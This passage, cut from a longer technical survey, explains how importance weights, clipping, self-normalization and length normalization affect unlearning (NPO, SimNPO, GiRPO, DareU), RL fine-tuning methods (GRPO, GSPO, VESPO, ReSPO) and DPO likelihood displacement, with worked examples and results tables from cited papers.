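The floor of 0.01 has no effect for the first 99 steps. After that, it makes the log-probability fall by 0.01 at every step. This drift is a hundred times slower than under gradient ascent, but it is still linear.

The theorem assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, that the inputs have lengths within fixed limits, and that any two inputs are nearly at right angles, with an overlap of at most a constant divided by the number of examples. Under these assumptions, each example moves almost independently of the others. But in a language model, forgetting one biography can easily affect another because the two share vocabulary and sentence structure. The theorem also leaves out the retain term.

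Zhang and colleagues measure distance by the change in the model's predictions on the forget examples. So the theorem shows that NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten text more slowly, but it doesn't bound the harm to anything else. They studied that harm in experiments, including one on artificial data with 200 forget and 1,000 retain examples, where they compared each unlearned model with one trained on the retain set alone. Gradient ascent and NPO both came close to that model on the forget examples within 1,200 steps. Gradient ascent then kept moving away from it on the retain examples, even with a retain term. With a retain term, NPO's distance on the retain examples rose slowly and levelled off, although its learning rate was ten times as high.

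The proof also assumes ordinary gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with an optimizer such as AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW for their language models and note that it is insensitive to the scale of the loss. If every forget response's weight shrinks tenfold and the loss has no other term, AdamW largely undoes the reduction. NPO's smaller weights slow unlearning more reliably when a retain term or other responses contribute gradients that have not shrunk.

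Zhang and colleagues' theorem for NPO and Le Roux and colleagues' result for TOPR both require the weight on a negative example to fall to 0. The TOPR result covers any policy and any mixture of positive and negative rewards, but it gives no rate for the fall in log-probability. NPO's loss is also bounded for every β above 0, yet at β = 0.1 the log-probability in the table falls by 24 within 100 steps. The NPO theorem does give a rate, though only for a simple model trained on negative examples. Neither result implies that the fall stops. The log-probability keeps falling under every rule in the table, although under the bounded rules each further drop of the same size takes exponentially longer.

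### Different rules for each sign and tail

PPO's clip already meets the requirement for negative examples, since it removes a token's gradient once its ratio falls below 0.8. But the clip applies to each token separately, so a wrong response that has become much less likely as a whole can still contain many tokens with ratios above 0.8, and the loss keeps lowering their probabilities.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) adds a mask to GRPO that drops whole responses. It drops a response if its advantage is negative and its average log-ratio per token, log(π_old/π), exceeds a threshold, so correct responses always stay in. With a threshold of 0.1, the mask would drop a wrong response once its tokens had become about 10% less likely on average. The probabilities in π_old come from the software that generated the response, so the log-ratio includes numerical discrepancies between that software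 and the training software, as well as the effect of updates to the model. DeepSeek-AI reports that the mask stabilized some otherwise unstable training runs. It argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that wrong responses it would no longer write can mislead it.

The same report describes a case where unlikely text is pushed up too strongly. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model uses an estimate of the KL divergence from the sampled tokens. The usual estimate has a gradient weight of 1 − π_ref/π, so a token that is 100 times less likely than under the reference model is pushed up with a weight of 99, and the weight grows without limit as the token becomes less likely. DeepSeek-AI multiplies the estimate by the importance ratio, which changes the weight to (π/π_old) × log(π/π_ref). If the old copy and the reference model gave the token the same probability,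 the upward weight is now 0.01 × 4.6, or about 0.05. The corrected gradient is unbiased and far smaller for unlikely tokens, so in this case the change reduces both bias and variance.

Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, set out a separate rule for each combination of sign and tail, using the ratio W of the whole response:

| Reward | W near 0 | W far above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | The model is losing a good response, so keep the weight | The model has already learned it, so reduce the weight |
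| Negative | The model has already suppressed it, so reduce the weight | A few such responses could dominate, so reduce the weight |

PPO's clip takes effect when training has already made a positive example more likely or a negative one less likely. It gives little weight to a positive example that has become less likely, and it sets no limit on the weight of a negative one that has become more likely. ReSPO replaces the clip with two smooth weights: ½(1 + W)e^(1−W) for positive examples and √W × e^(2−2√W) for negative examples. Both equal 1 when W is 1.

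Chen and colleagues derived these weights by starting from a compromise between the behaviour policy's distribution and the current model's, then adding an exponential factor to limit variance. An earlier method, VESPO (2026), started from a similar compromise. By their account, its weight is W^β × e^(λ(1−W)), which falls to 0 as W approaches 0 or becomes very large, for both positive and negative examples. The recommended settings are β = 2 and λ = 3 for positive examples, and β = 3 and λ = 2 for negative ones. The table compares the resulting weights with TOPR's.

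| Rule | W = 0.01 | W = 0.1 | W = 1 | W = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOPR, positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VESPO, positive | 0.002 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| ReSPO, positive | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1 | 0.05 |
| TOPR, negative | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| VESPO, negative | 0.000007 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.04 |
| ReSPO, negative | 0.61 | 1.24 | 1 | 0.19 |

All three weights for negative examples eventually approach zero, but at very different speeds. ReSPO's weight rises at first, to 1.36 for a wrong response that has become four times less likely, and at W = 0.01 it is still about 60 times as large as TOPR's. A weight that vanishes in the limit may therefore still be large during a training run of ordinary length.

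Reducing the weight on a wrong response with a high ratio also weakens the correction of a mistake the model has become more likely to make. In reinforcement learning, the next batch of fresh responses will contain the mistake more often, so training gets another chance to correct it, which a fixed dataset doesn't provide.

To test the rules, Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. They divided each batch of generated responses into 8, 16 or 32 parts and made one update on each, so the last update used responses from a copy of the model that was 7, 15 or 31 updates old. GSPO, one of the baselines, clips the length-adjusted ratio of the whole response. The figures are average accuracies on six benchmarks, in percent, with standard errors between 1.2 and 1.9 points.

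| Model | Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO | ReSPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32 | 28.3 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 47.7 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 49.3 | 51.2 |

On the smaller model, both smooth weights clearly beat both forms of clipping, while VESPO and ReSPO differed by less than the margin of error. On the larger model, the four methods performed equally well with 8 updates per batch, and ReSPO led by two or three points with more updates. Chen and colleagues attribute ReSPO's advantage to correct responses with low ratios. Long responses tend to have low ratios because their log-ratios add up over more tokens, and under ReSPO the model learned to write longer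 solutions sooner. But VESPO and ReSPO also treat negative examples very differently, so comparing the two cannot confirm this explanation.

### Unlearning with policy optimization

Some unlearning methods adopt policy optimization in full. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, 2026) presents GiRPO, a method for making an agent forget a particular sequence of actions while still being able to complete the task another way. An attacker might, for instance, have planted a harmful step in a training example that otherwise succeeds. GiRPO has the agent attempt the task several times, then adds the unwanted sequence to the group of attempts as though the agent had produced it, with a reward slightly below that of the worst real attempt.

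GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can exaggerate small differences between them. Suppose four real attempts all earn 10 and the unwanted sequence earns 9.9. If the calculation includes all five rewards, the real attempts each get an advantage of 0.5 only because the unwanted sequence lowered the average. GiRPO therefore calculates the mean and standard deviation from the real attempts alone. Their advantages are then 0, but the standard deviation is also 0, so the unwanted sequence's advantage is −0.1 divided by a number close to 0, which gives a large negative number. To limit this, GiRPO replaces any advantage below −λ with −λ. With λ = 0.1, the unwanted sequence's advantage becomes −0.1.

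Shi and Wang call this step lower clipping. It sets a minimum for a negative number, which limits how large the push can be. The name is easy to confuse with a lower limit on the weight, which would instead keep the push from fading.

However, GiRPO does not make the push fade as the sequence becomes less likely. PPO's clip compares the current model with the copy from the start of the round, so the ratio starts each round at 1, even if earlier rounds have made the sequence a million times less likely. The clip limits how far a token's probability can fall within one round, and λ limits the strength of each step, but the sequence's log-probability can still fall at a steady rate over many rounds. By Le Roux and colleagues' criterion, GiRPO slows the drift but does not bound it.

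That weakness did not show up in the tests. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Shi and Wang trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent to forget one action sequence for each of 650 cleaning tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they used a 7-billion-parameter agent and 100 tasks. The table shows, in percent, how often the agents repeated an unwanted sequence exactly and how often they completed the corresponding tasks.

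| Method | ALFWorld: repeated | ALFWorld: completed | WebShop: repeated | WebShop: completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 33.9 | 91.5 | 19.4 | 68.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 54.5 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 58.7 |
| GiRPO | 1.4 | 88.4 | 3.9 | 76.2 |

Much of NPO's failure on ALFWorld came from its retain set, which contained only other kinds of task. When Shi and Wang added alternative solutions for the cleaning tasks to this set, NPO's completion rate rose from 1.2% to 87.9%, although it then repeated 12.0% of the unwanted sequences. GiRPO trains on the agent's own attempts, so its training data includes other ways of doing the same tasks from the start. Its lead over NPO therefore cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

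DareU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), uses PPO to train the model on its own answers to questions about the forget set, rather than on fixed negative examples. A classifier estimates whose data each answer resembles, and the reward is higher when the answer resembles the forget set less. Because sampling is on-policy, a forgotten answer that the model has stopped producing no longer appears in the training data, so the push against it fades without any special weight.

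The reward also reduces the incentive to produce nonsense. In one example, models were asked which book by a fictitious author best reflected his father's profession as a radiologist. A model trained without the author's data invented a plausible title, which the classifier scored at 0.006 for resemblance to the forget set. A collapsed model repeated the word "keen", which scored 0.28. However, the repeated "keen" was less likely under the original model than the invented title, so an objective that only lowers likelihood would favour the nonsense.

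### When the push fades too soon

A vanishing weight can also stop unlearning before the model has forgotten. Suppose a memorized answer has 60 tokens, and training has lowered each token's probability from 0.95 to 0.80. A model that always chooses the most likely token would still recite the answer word for word. But the ratio for the whole answer is already about 0.00003. TOPR would use that ratio as the weight, and NPO with β = 1 would use 0.00007, so unlearning has practically stopped. With β = 0.1, the NPO weight is still 0.53. A small β therefore guards against stopping too early, but it also makes the answer's probability fall faster later on. Weighting each token separately also helps, because a single token's ratio falls much less than the ratio for the whole answer.

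Several comparisons show signs of incomplete unlearning. Lu, Pan and colleagues measured how much of the original answers the models still reproduced for 10% of the TOFU data, on a scale from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.848 before unlearning and 0.375 when retrained without that data. It scored 0.640 after NPO and 0.465 after DareU. On WebShop, NPO lowered the rate of repeated sequences only from 19.4% to 16.9%.

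The weights may have vanished too soon, but these results do not prove that they did. On a Llama 2 model, Lu, Pan and colleagues found that NPO forgot too much, scoring 0.286 when the retrained model scored 0.381. On WebShop, the retain term could also explain the result. Shi and Wang weighted it ten times as heavily as the forget term, and found that larger multiples preserved more ability but weakened forgetting. The two causes can reinforce each other, since a constant retain term gains influence as the forget weights shrink. To separate them, an experimenter would have to record the weights and check whether the surviving answers are the ones whose weights vanished.

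Even a well-chosen rate of decline doesn't determine where the decline should stop. Lu, Pan and colleagues found that a retrained model gives the forget answers widely varying log-probabilities, because the retained data make some of them easier to guess than others. NPO's weight depends only on how far an answer's log-probability has fallen from its starting value. Two answers that began equally likely and have fallen equally far therefore get the same weight, even if one is already below its log-probability under the retrained model and the other is still far above.

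## Normalizing the weights

Caps and fading weights act on each response separately, so the total weight in a batch can still drift. Self-normalization divides a weighted sum by that total. Length normalization serves a different purpose, rescaling each response by its number of tokens.

### The self-normalized estimator

With w for a response's importance ratio and R for its reward, the two estimates of expected reward from n samples are

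plain = (1/n) Σ wR

self-normalized = Σ wR / Σ w

The ratios average 1 over the behaviour policy's output, so the two denominators are nearly equal in a large sample. A small batch may by chance contain too many responses with large ratios. The normalized estimate's numerator and denominator are then both too large, and the errors partly cancel.

The price is a small bias, because the average of a quotient differs from the quotient of the averages. If V is the true expected reward, then for large n

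bias ≈ −(1/n) × average over μ of w²(R − V)

variance ≈ (1/n) × average over μ of w²(R − V)²

The squared bias shrinks as 1/n² and the variance as 1/n, so the variance soon accounts for most of the error. In the earlier two-response example, where B earns 1 and has a ratio of 3, self-normalization lowers the variance per sample from 1.44 to about 0.36. With ten samples, the self-normalized estimate has a bias of −0.07 and a mean squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.144 for the exact ratio and 0.104 for truncation at 2.

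Self-normalization can also raise the variance. If A earns the reward of 1 instead of B, the rewarded response has the small ratio, and the plain estimate has a variance of only 0.04 per sample, while the self-normalized one still has 0.36. Dividing by the total weight helps when samples with large weights also have large values of wR, but here the response with the large weight earns no reward.

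### Additive baselines

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that reduces the variance of an estimate. Self-normalization uses the mean weight, whose expected value is 1, by dividing by it. The alternative is to subtract a baseline b from the rewards and add it back at the end:

b + (1/n) Σ w(R − b)

This is unbiased for any b fixed in advance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples self-normalization is equivalent to using V as the baseline. The baseline with the lowest variance is the covariance of w and wR divided by the variance of w, which usually differs from V. For the two-response example, the variances per sample are:

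| Rewarded response | Best baseline | Plain (b = 0) | Self-normalized (b ≈ V) | Best baseline used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0 |
| A | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0 |

The best baseline removes all the variance only because there are two possible responses. With more than two, some variance usually remains, but in large samples it is never more than the variance under self-normalization.

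In practice, the best baseline has to be estimated from data. Using the same sample for the baseline and the final estimate adds a bias of the same order as self-normalization does, and using separate parts of the data avoids this. Jeunen and Gupta consider the difference negligible when the two policies are close, and they still call self-normalization a convenient default for very small samples. London, Buchholz and colleagues, in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, had recommended self-normalization for evaluating ranked lists because it needs no tuning and controlled variance well on synthetic data. Jeunen and Gupta extend their proof to that setting, one list position at a time.

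Their theorem concerns the evaluation of a fixed policy. In training, subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged only if the weights are exact importance ratios. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *VESPO* that this fails for reshaped weights such as theirs. With such weights, a baseline also changes the relative influence of correct and wrong examples, as in the TOPR experiments.

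### Propensity overfitting

A more serious problem arises when a learner chooses the policy that looks best on a fixed sample. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call this propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. A propensity is the probability that the behaviour policy gave to a logged response. They score responses by losses, so lower is better.

Suppose a log contains two responses to a prompt, with losses of 1 and 2, and the behaviour policy gave each a probability of 0.25. Training then lowers both probabilities to 0.025, so both importance ratios are 0.1. The plain estimate of the expected loss falls from 1.5 to (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2)/2 = 0.15, while the self-normalized estimate stays at 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

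The estimate fell to 0.15 because the model now puts 95% of its probability on responses that the log doesn't contain. If those responses all have a loss of 10, the true expected loss has risen from 5.75 to about 9.6. The plain estimator is unbiased for any policy chosen before the data are seen, but the learner chose this policy after seeing which responses were in the log.

Swaminathan and Joachims' earlier paper, *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), noted that when no loss is negative, a policy that avoids every logged response gets the best possible estimate, 0. It proposed shifting all losses to between −1 and 0, so that avoiding the logged responses gives the worst estimate. But the learner can then exploit the weights by giving those responses too much probability. Swaminathan and Joachims illustrate this with k prompts and k possible responses, where the behaviour policy picks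 uniformly and every loss is −1 or −2. If each prompt appears at most once in the log, a policy that always repeats the logged response has a ratio of k on every example. With k = 1,000, its estimated loss is −1,000 or lower, although no response has a loss below −2.

A self-normalized estimate always lies within the range of the observed losses, and adding a constant to every loss shifts the estimate by that constant. To test whether self-normalization prevents overfitting, Swaminathan and Joachims simulated logs from datasets whose items can have several labels. A weak classifier trained on 5% of the data produced the logged predictions, and the learner saw only how many labels each prediction got wrong. The table shows the mean importance ratio on the training log, which should be near 1, and the number of wrong labels per test item, averaged over ten runs.

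| Estimator | Losses shifted to be | TMC: mean ratio | TMC: wrong labels | LYRL: mean ratio | LYRL: wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Positive | 0.00 | 17.3 | 0.18 | 2.40 |
| Plain | Negative | 2.80 | 2.15 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Self-normalized | Positive | 0.94 | 2.08 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Self-normalized | Negative | 0.94 | 2.07 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

TMC has 22 possible labels, so random guessing would get about 11 wrong. With positive losses, the plain estimator produced a classifier that did worse than chance and almost never made the logged predictions. The mean ratio, which can be computed without test data, showed the failure in each case.

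All four rows include a penalty on the estimate's variance. Without the penalty, the self-normalized learner got 3.61 labels wrong on TMC, slightly more than the 3.44 of the classifier that produced the log. Self-normalization therefore removed one source of overfitting, but not all of them.

### Leaving the data under self-normalization

Self-normalization removes the reward for lowering every logged probability by the same factor, but it doesn't penalize doing so. The two logged responses from the earlier example have losses of 1 and 2. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 gets a self-normalized estimate of 1.33. A model that gives them 0.025 and 0.0025 gets a lower estimate, 1.09, even though it puts 97% of its probability on other responses. A learner can therefore lower its estimate while moving probability away from the logged responses, provided that the probabilities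 of the worse ones fall by a larger factor than those of the better ones.

More data won't help if the model now produces responses that the behaviour policy never generates. If such responses make up 90% of the model's output, the mean ratio tends to 0.1, and the self-normalized estimate tends to the average loss of the other 10%.

Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, expect that directly optimizing the estimated reward would lead to overfitting, so they optimize a pessimistic bound that subtracts a multiple of the estimate's estimated variance from the estimate. They also widen the bound when the effective sample size is low. If every importance ratio fell by the same factor, the mean ratio would fall too, but the self-normalized variance and the effective sample size would not change, because the factor cancels in both.

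### Comparing DPO

Likelihood displacement looks similar, since the DPO loss improves while both responses in a pair become less likely. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability falls from −20 to −26 and the rejected one's from −22 to −40. The log-ratios to the reference model are then −6 and −18. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (−6 + 18) = 1.2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.26.

How similar the two failures are depends on which changes lower the loss. The table compares DPO with both estimators on one pair of responses, assuming that the reference model generated both and that the loss is 1 for the preferred response and 2 for the rejected one.

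| Change in log-probability (preferred, rejected) | Plain estimate | Self-normalized estimate | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| −6, −6 | 0.004 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| −6, −18 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 0, −12 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 0, −18 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Only the plain estimate improves when both responses fall equally. In the example, the preferred response's fall of 6 made the DPO loss worse, since the loss would have been 0.15 without it. In propensity overfitting, the objective rewards moving probability off the data, whereas DPO just doesn't penalize a fall that both responses share.

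The algebra also puts DPO closer to self-normalization. The sigmoid in its loss is

σ(m) = (r⁺)^β / [ (r⁺)^β + (r⁻)^β ]

This is the self-normalized estimate of expected reward from two samples, with a reward of 1 for the preferred response, 0 for the rejected one, and each ratio raised to the power β. Differentiating a self-normalized loss gives a similar result. Each response's gradient weight is

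w(L − L̂) / Σ w

where L is its loss and L̂ is the self-normalized estimate. With two responses, these weights are equal and opposite, like DPO's.

This comparison relies on the formulas alone. DPO normalizes each pair separately, so the large-sample results don't apply, and its denominators are often not the true behaviour policy's probabilities. Still, the DPO loss is the same for the third and fourth rows of the table, so it can't reveal displacement. Its gradient pushes the preferred response's probability up, so any measured displacement needs another cause, such as an update against the rejected response that also lowers the preferred response's probability because the two share parameters.

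Weighting DPO by importance ratios could bring back propensity overfitting. The DPO loss is always positive, so if the gradient also flows through the weight, training can lower the weighted loss by making both responses unlikely. Treating the weight as a constant when computing the gradient avoids this.

### Why forget sets are different

The goal of unlearning is to move probability away from the recorded text, so the behaviour that counts as overfitting in policy evaluation is correct for the forget set. However, the forget loss doesn't control where the probability goes.

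Self-normalizing the loss would stop unlearning. If every forget response has a loss of 1, the estimate L̂ is 1 whatever probabilities the model assigns to them, so L − L̂ is 0 for each one.

Dividing fixed gradient weights by their sum cancels any proportional fall common to all of them. Suppose all 32 forget responses in a batch have become e⁵⁰ times less likely, so that NPO with β = 0.1 gives each a weight of 0.013. Rescaling the weights to average 1 raises each one to 1, and the update becomes gradient ascent again. Chen and colleagues distinguish ReSPO's plain average from this kind of self-normalization. Their code divides by the number of tokens in the batch, which keeps the responses' relative weights and doesn't cancel a fall in all of them.

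### Length normalization in GSPO

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces GRPO's token ratios with one ratio per response, raised to the power 1/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. The paper says that without the exponent, changes in a few tokens could make the response ratio swing widely, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko, 2026) explains that Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization (GMPO) uses the same exponent to reduce the influence of outlying tokens. If 99 tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 50, the ordinary mean is 1.49 and the geometric mean is 1.04.

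The exponent reduces variance by removing most of the correction. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses with 500 tokens each, it brings every weight close to 1, which raises the effective sample size from about 7 to almost exactly 1,000. Chen and colleagues, who credit the point to Shen and colleagues, show that for responses of length T the weighted data follow a distribution proportional to μ^(1−1/T) π^(1/T). The current model's exponent is 0.01 at 100 tokens and 0.001 at 1,000, so the weighted data stay closer to the behaviour policy as responses get longer.

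The table shows this length-dependent bias for responses whose average log-ratio per token is 0.0002. The last column gives GSPO's published clipping limits, 0.9997 and 1.0004, converted to ratios for whole responses.

| Tokens | Exact response ratio | GSPO weight | Clipping limits as response ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.0002 | 0.97 and 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.22 | 1.0002 | 0.74 and 1.49 |
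| 10,000 | 7.4 | 1.0002 | 0.05 and 55 |

GSPO's single clipping range sets the same limit on the average per-token change for responses of every length, so the probability of a long response as a whole can change much more before GSPO drops it.

Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a mixture-of-experts model, making four updates per batch. It learned faster than GRPO, although it clipped a share of tokens about 100 times larger. Unlike GSPO, GRPO also needed a technique that reuses the original choice of experts when computing ratios. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to matching the unit of weighting to the unit of reward. But GSPO's weights are so close to 1 that they hardly correct for the sampling distribution. The gain seems more likely to come from dropping whole responses and giving all tokens in a response equal weight.

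GSPO's gradient contains a second length factor. Differentiating the normalized ratio divides the sum of the token gradients by |y|, so each token's gradient gets a tenth as much weight in a 1,000-token response as in a 100-token response. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes a collapse in response length under GSPO to this kind of length bias, and multiplies each response's loss by its length. This cancels the division but leaves the exponent in the ratio.

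Shen and colleagues found the opposite problem when they added length normalization to VESPO. Dividing by T made training collapse at around step 350, and dividing by √T caused repeated gradient spikes, while training was stable without normalization. They report that long responses dominated the gradient and pushed the model towards even longer output. The two findings are compatible because VESPO sums the token gradients without GSPO's division by length.

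The VESPO test may also have changed something besides length. In the 500-token example, the median response has a ratio of 0.08. VESPO gives it a weight of about 0.10 if it is correct and 0.003 if it is wrong, but with the exponent 1/T both weights are about 1. The normalized version therefore no longer weakens the push on wrong responses as their ratio falls, and this change could cause a collapse by itself.

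Benchmark comparisons of VESPO and GSPO are inconclusive. Shen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 70.0% for VESPO and 59.1% for GSPO with eight updates per batch on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Chen and colleagues used the same base model and number of updates but different benchmarks, and found the two methods about equal.

### Length normalization in SimNPO

SimNPO also uses a geometric mean and divides by length, but for unlearning. Fan and colleagues argue that long forget responses are easier to unlearn and so need a weaker push. After NPO had unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors, they tested whether the model differed from a retrained one. The p-value, where higher is better, was 0.81 on the longer half of the forget responses and 0.58 on the shorter half.

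The exponent also affects when the unlearning gradient shrinks. Suppose unlearning has lowered the average token probability from 0.9 to 0.5. With β = 0.1, NPO's weight is 0.47 for a 20-token response but 0.006 for a 100-token one. In SimNPO, the corresponding factor depends only on the average token probability, so it is the same for both responses. SimNPO also divides by length, so the 100-token response gets a fifth of the 20-token response's weight, which offsets its having five times as many token gradients.

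On the whole TOFU forget set, SimNPO scored 0.99 and NPO 0.79 on the same test, with nearly equal performance on other material (0.58 and 0.57, against 0.62 before unlearning). On the books part of MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news and books, SimNPO scored 48.3 on retained knowledge and NPO 23.7, compared with 67.0 before unlearning. SimNPO also drops the reference model, so these comparisons don't show the effect of dividing by length alone. Fan and colleagues isolated that effect by setting β to 0, which turns SimNPO into gradient ascent with a weight of 1/|y|. With a retain term, this did better than ordinary gradient ascent with the same kind of term, so part of the benefit comes from dividing by length.

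The objection to GSPO's exponent doesn't directly apply to SimNPO. GSPO's ratio is meant to correct for the behaviour policy, and the exponent distorts that correction, but SimNPO makes no such correction. Dividing by length changes SimNPO's objective to use the average log-probability per token of each forget response instead of the total. Whether this is a bias depends on whether unlearning is supposed to lower the average or the total.

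## Checking whether preferred answers lose probability

Likelihood displacement cannot be detected from the DPO loss, so practitioners have to record the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately during training. They also have to check which responses gained the lost probability.

### What to log

Razin and colleagues measure displacement by the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training data. Very different changes can produce the same average, so it helps to also record the share of pairs whose preferred response lost log-probability, and the change at each token. If a 200-token response has lost 10 in log-probability, every token may have become about 5% less likely, or a single token may have become about 22,000 times less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to such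 outlier tokens.

The lost probability is easiest to trace when each response is a single token. In one set of runs, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. Most of the notable gains went to other spellings, such as "yes", so this displacement was benign. When they trained the model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell less, from 0.98 to 0.39, but the tokens that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The size of the drop therefore did not show which displacement was benign.

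For longer responses, probability can move to too many alternatives to list. A practical substitute is to sample new responses before and during training and sort them into categories, such as refusals and non-refusals. Displacement is less likely to be harmless in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance on mathematics and reasoning.

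### A case without sampling

Suppose a model chooses among three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and has a separate logit for each. One unit step of gradient ascent on the third option's loss lowers its logit by 0.9 and raises each other logit by that option's probability, 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The second option loses probability even though its logit rises, because the first option's logit rises more.

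| | First option | Second option | Third option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| After a step with weight 1 | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| After a step with weight 0.1 | 0.614 | 0.298 | 0.088 |
| Same fall in the third option as with weight 1, shared in proportion | 0.649 | 0.325 | 0.026 |

For a very small step, an option that the loss doesn't mention loses probability if

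its own probability + the negative example's probability < the sum of all the squared probabilities

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.46. The weight on the negative example doesn't appear in this condition. It changes the size of the step but not the initial direction.

The step with weight 0.1 is also the exact policy gradient, averaged over all three options, for a reward of −1 on the third option and 0 on the others. It has no variance because it uses no samples, yet the second option's probability still falls.

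A weight that shrinks as the third option's probability falls can still limit how much probability the second option loses. Suppose the third option's probability has dropped to 0.01 and the other two have kept their proportions. With a constant weight, the second option's log-probability falls at a rate of 0.20 per unit of step size, up from 0.06. The exact policy gradient multiplies this rate by the third option's probability, so the rate drops from 0.006 to 0.002.

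### The squeezing effect

Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Lowering one output's probability moves most of the lost probability to whichever output was already the most likely. The effect is stronger when the distribution is concentrated on few outputs and when the negative example is already unlikely. Both follow from the condition above, since concentration raises the sum of squares and an unlikely negative example lowers the left side.

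However, squeezing in a single step doesn't explain why a preferred response would lose probability. If the second option is preferred and the third rejected, the combined step raises the second logit by 1, lowers the third by 1 and leaves the first unchanged, because the upward and downward pushes cancel there. The probabilities become 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03, so the preferred option gains.

According to Ren, this cancellation requires both pushes to act in the same context. Two responses to a prompt share their context only until they first differ. After that, the push against each rejected token acts on a next-token distribution that the preferred response never reaches, so squeezing can accumulate over the sequence.

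To test this, Ren trained a small model that predicts each token from the previous one, using a vocabulary of 16 and random sequences of equal length. Training on positive sequences alone flattened the model's predictions. Adding negative sequences with equal and opposite weights made the predictions more concentrated. The positive sequences spread their probability increases over many tokens, while the negative sequences kept moving probability to tokens that were already likely.

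Ren saw a similar pattern in language models trained with ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. During DPO, nearly all the tracked responses became less likely, including random strings of words that resembled neither response in the pair. Probability rose for the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred response. This sequence may not be a sensible answer, and Ren links the model's growing confidence in it to the repeated phrases that some DPO models produce.

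*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in models that take both images and text, and attributes it to rejected responses that are already unlikely under the model. DPO's sigmoid factor often fails to suppress the gradient from these responses, which is consistent with the earlier calculations for a small β.

### Why similar responses interfere

The two responses in a pair also affect each other through the parameters they share. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities. A small step on the DPO loss for one pair changes the preferred log-probability in proportion to

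βσ(−m) × ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

The first term in the brackets is the effect of pushing towards the preferred response, and the second is the side effect of pushing against the rejected one. The preferred response's probability falls if the second term is larger. DPO's weight, βσ(−m), is always positive, so it cannot change the sign.

Razin and colleagues analysed this interference through the model's last layer. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the dot product of this vector and the token's own vector, its unembedding. Suppose the unembeddings are (2, 0) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If training changes only the hidden embedding, preferring "No" over "Never" moves it in the direction (2, 0) − (2, −1) = (0, 1). The subtraction cancels what the two unembeddings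 have in common, and the remaining direction happens to point partly towards "Yes". A unit step leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. As a result, the probability of "No" drops from 0.6 to 0.41 and that of "Yes" rises from 0.3 to 0.56.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With H⁺ and H⁻ for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, it is

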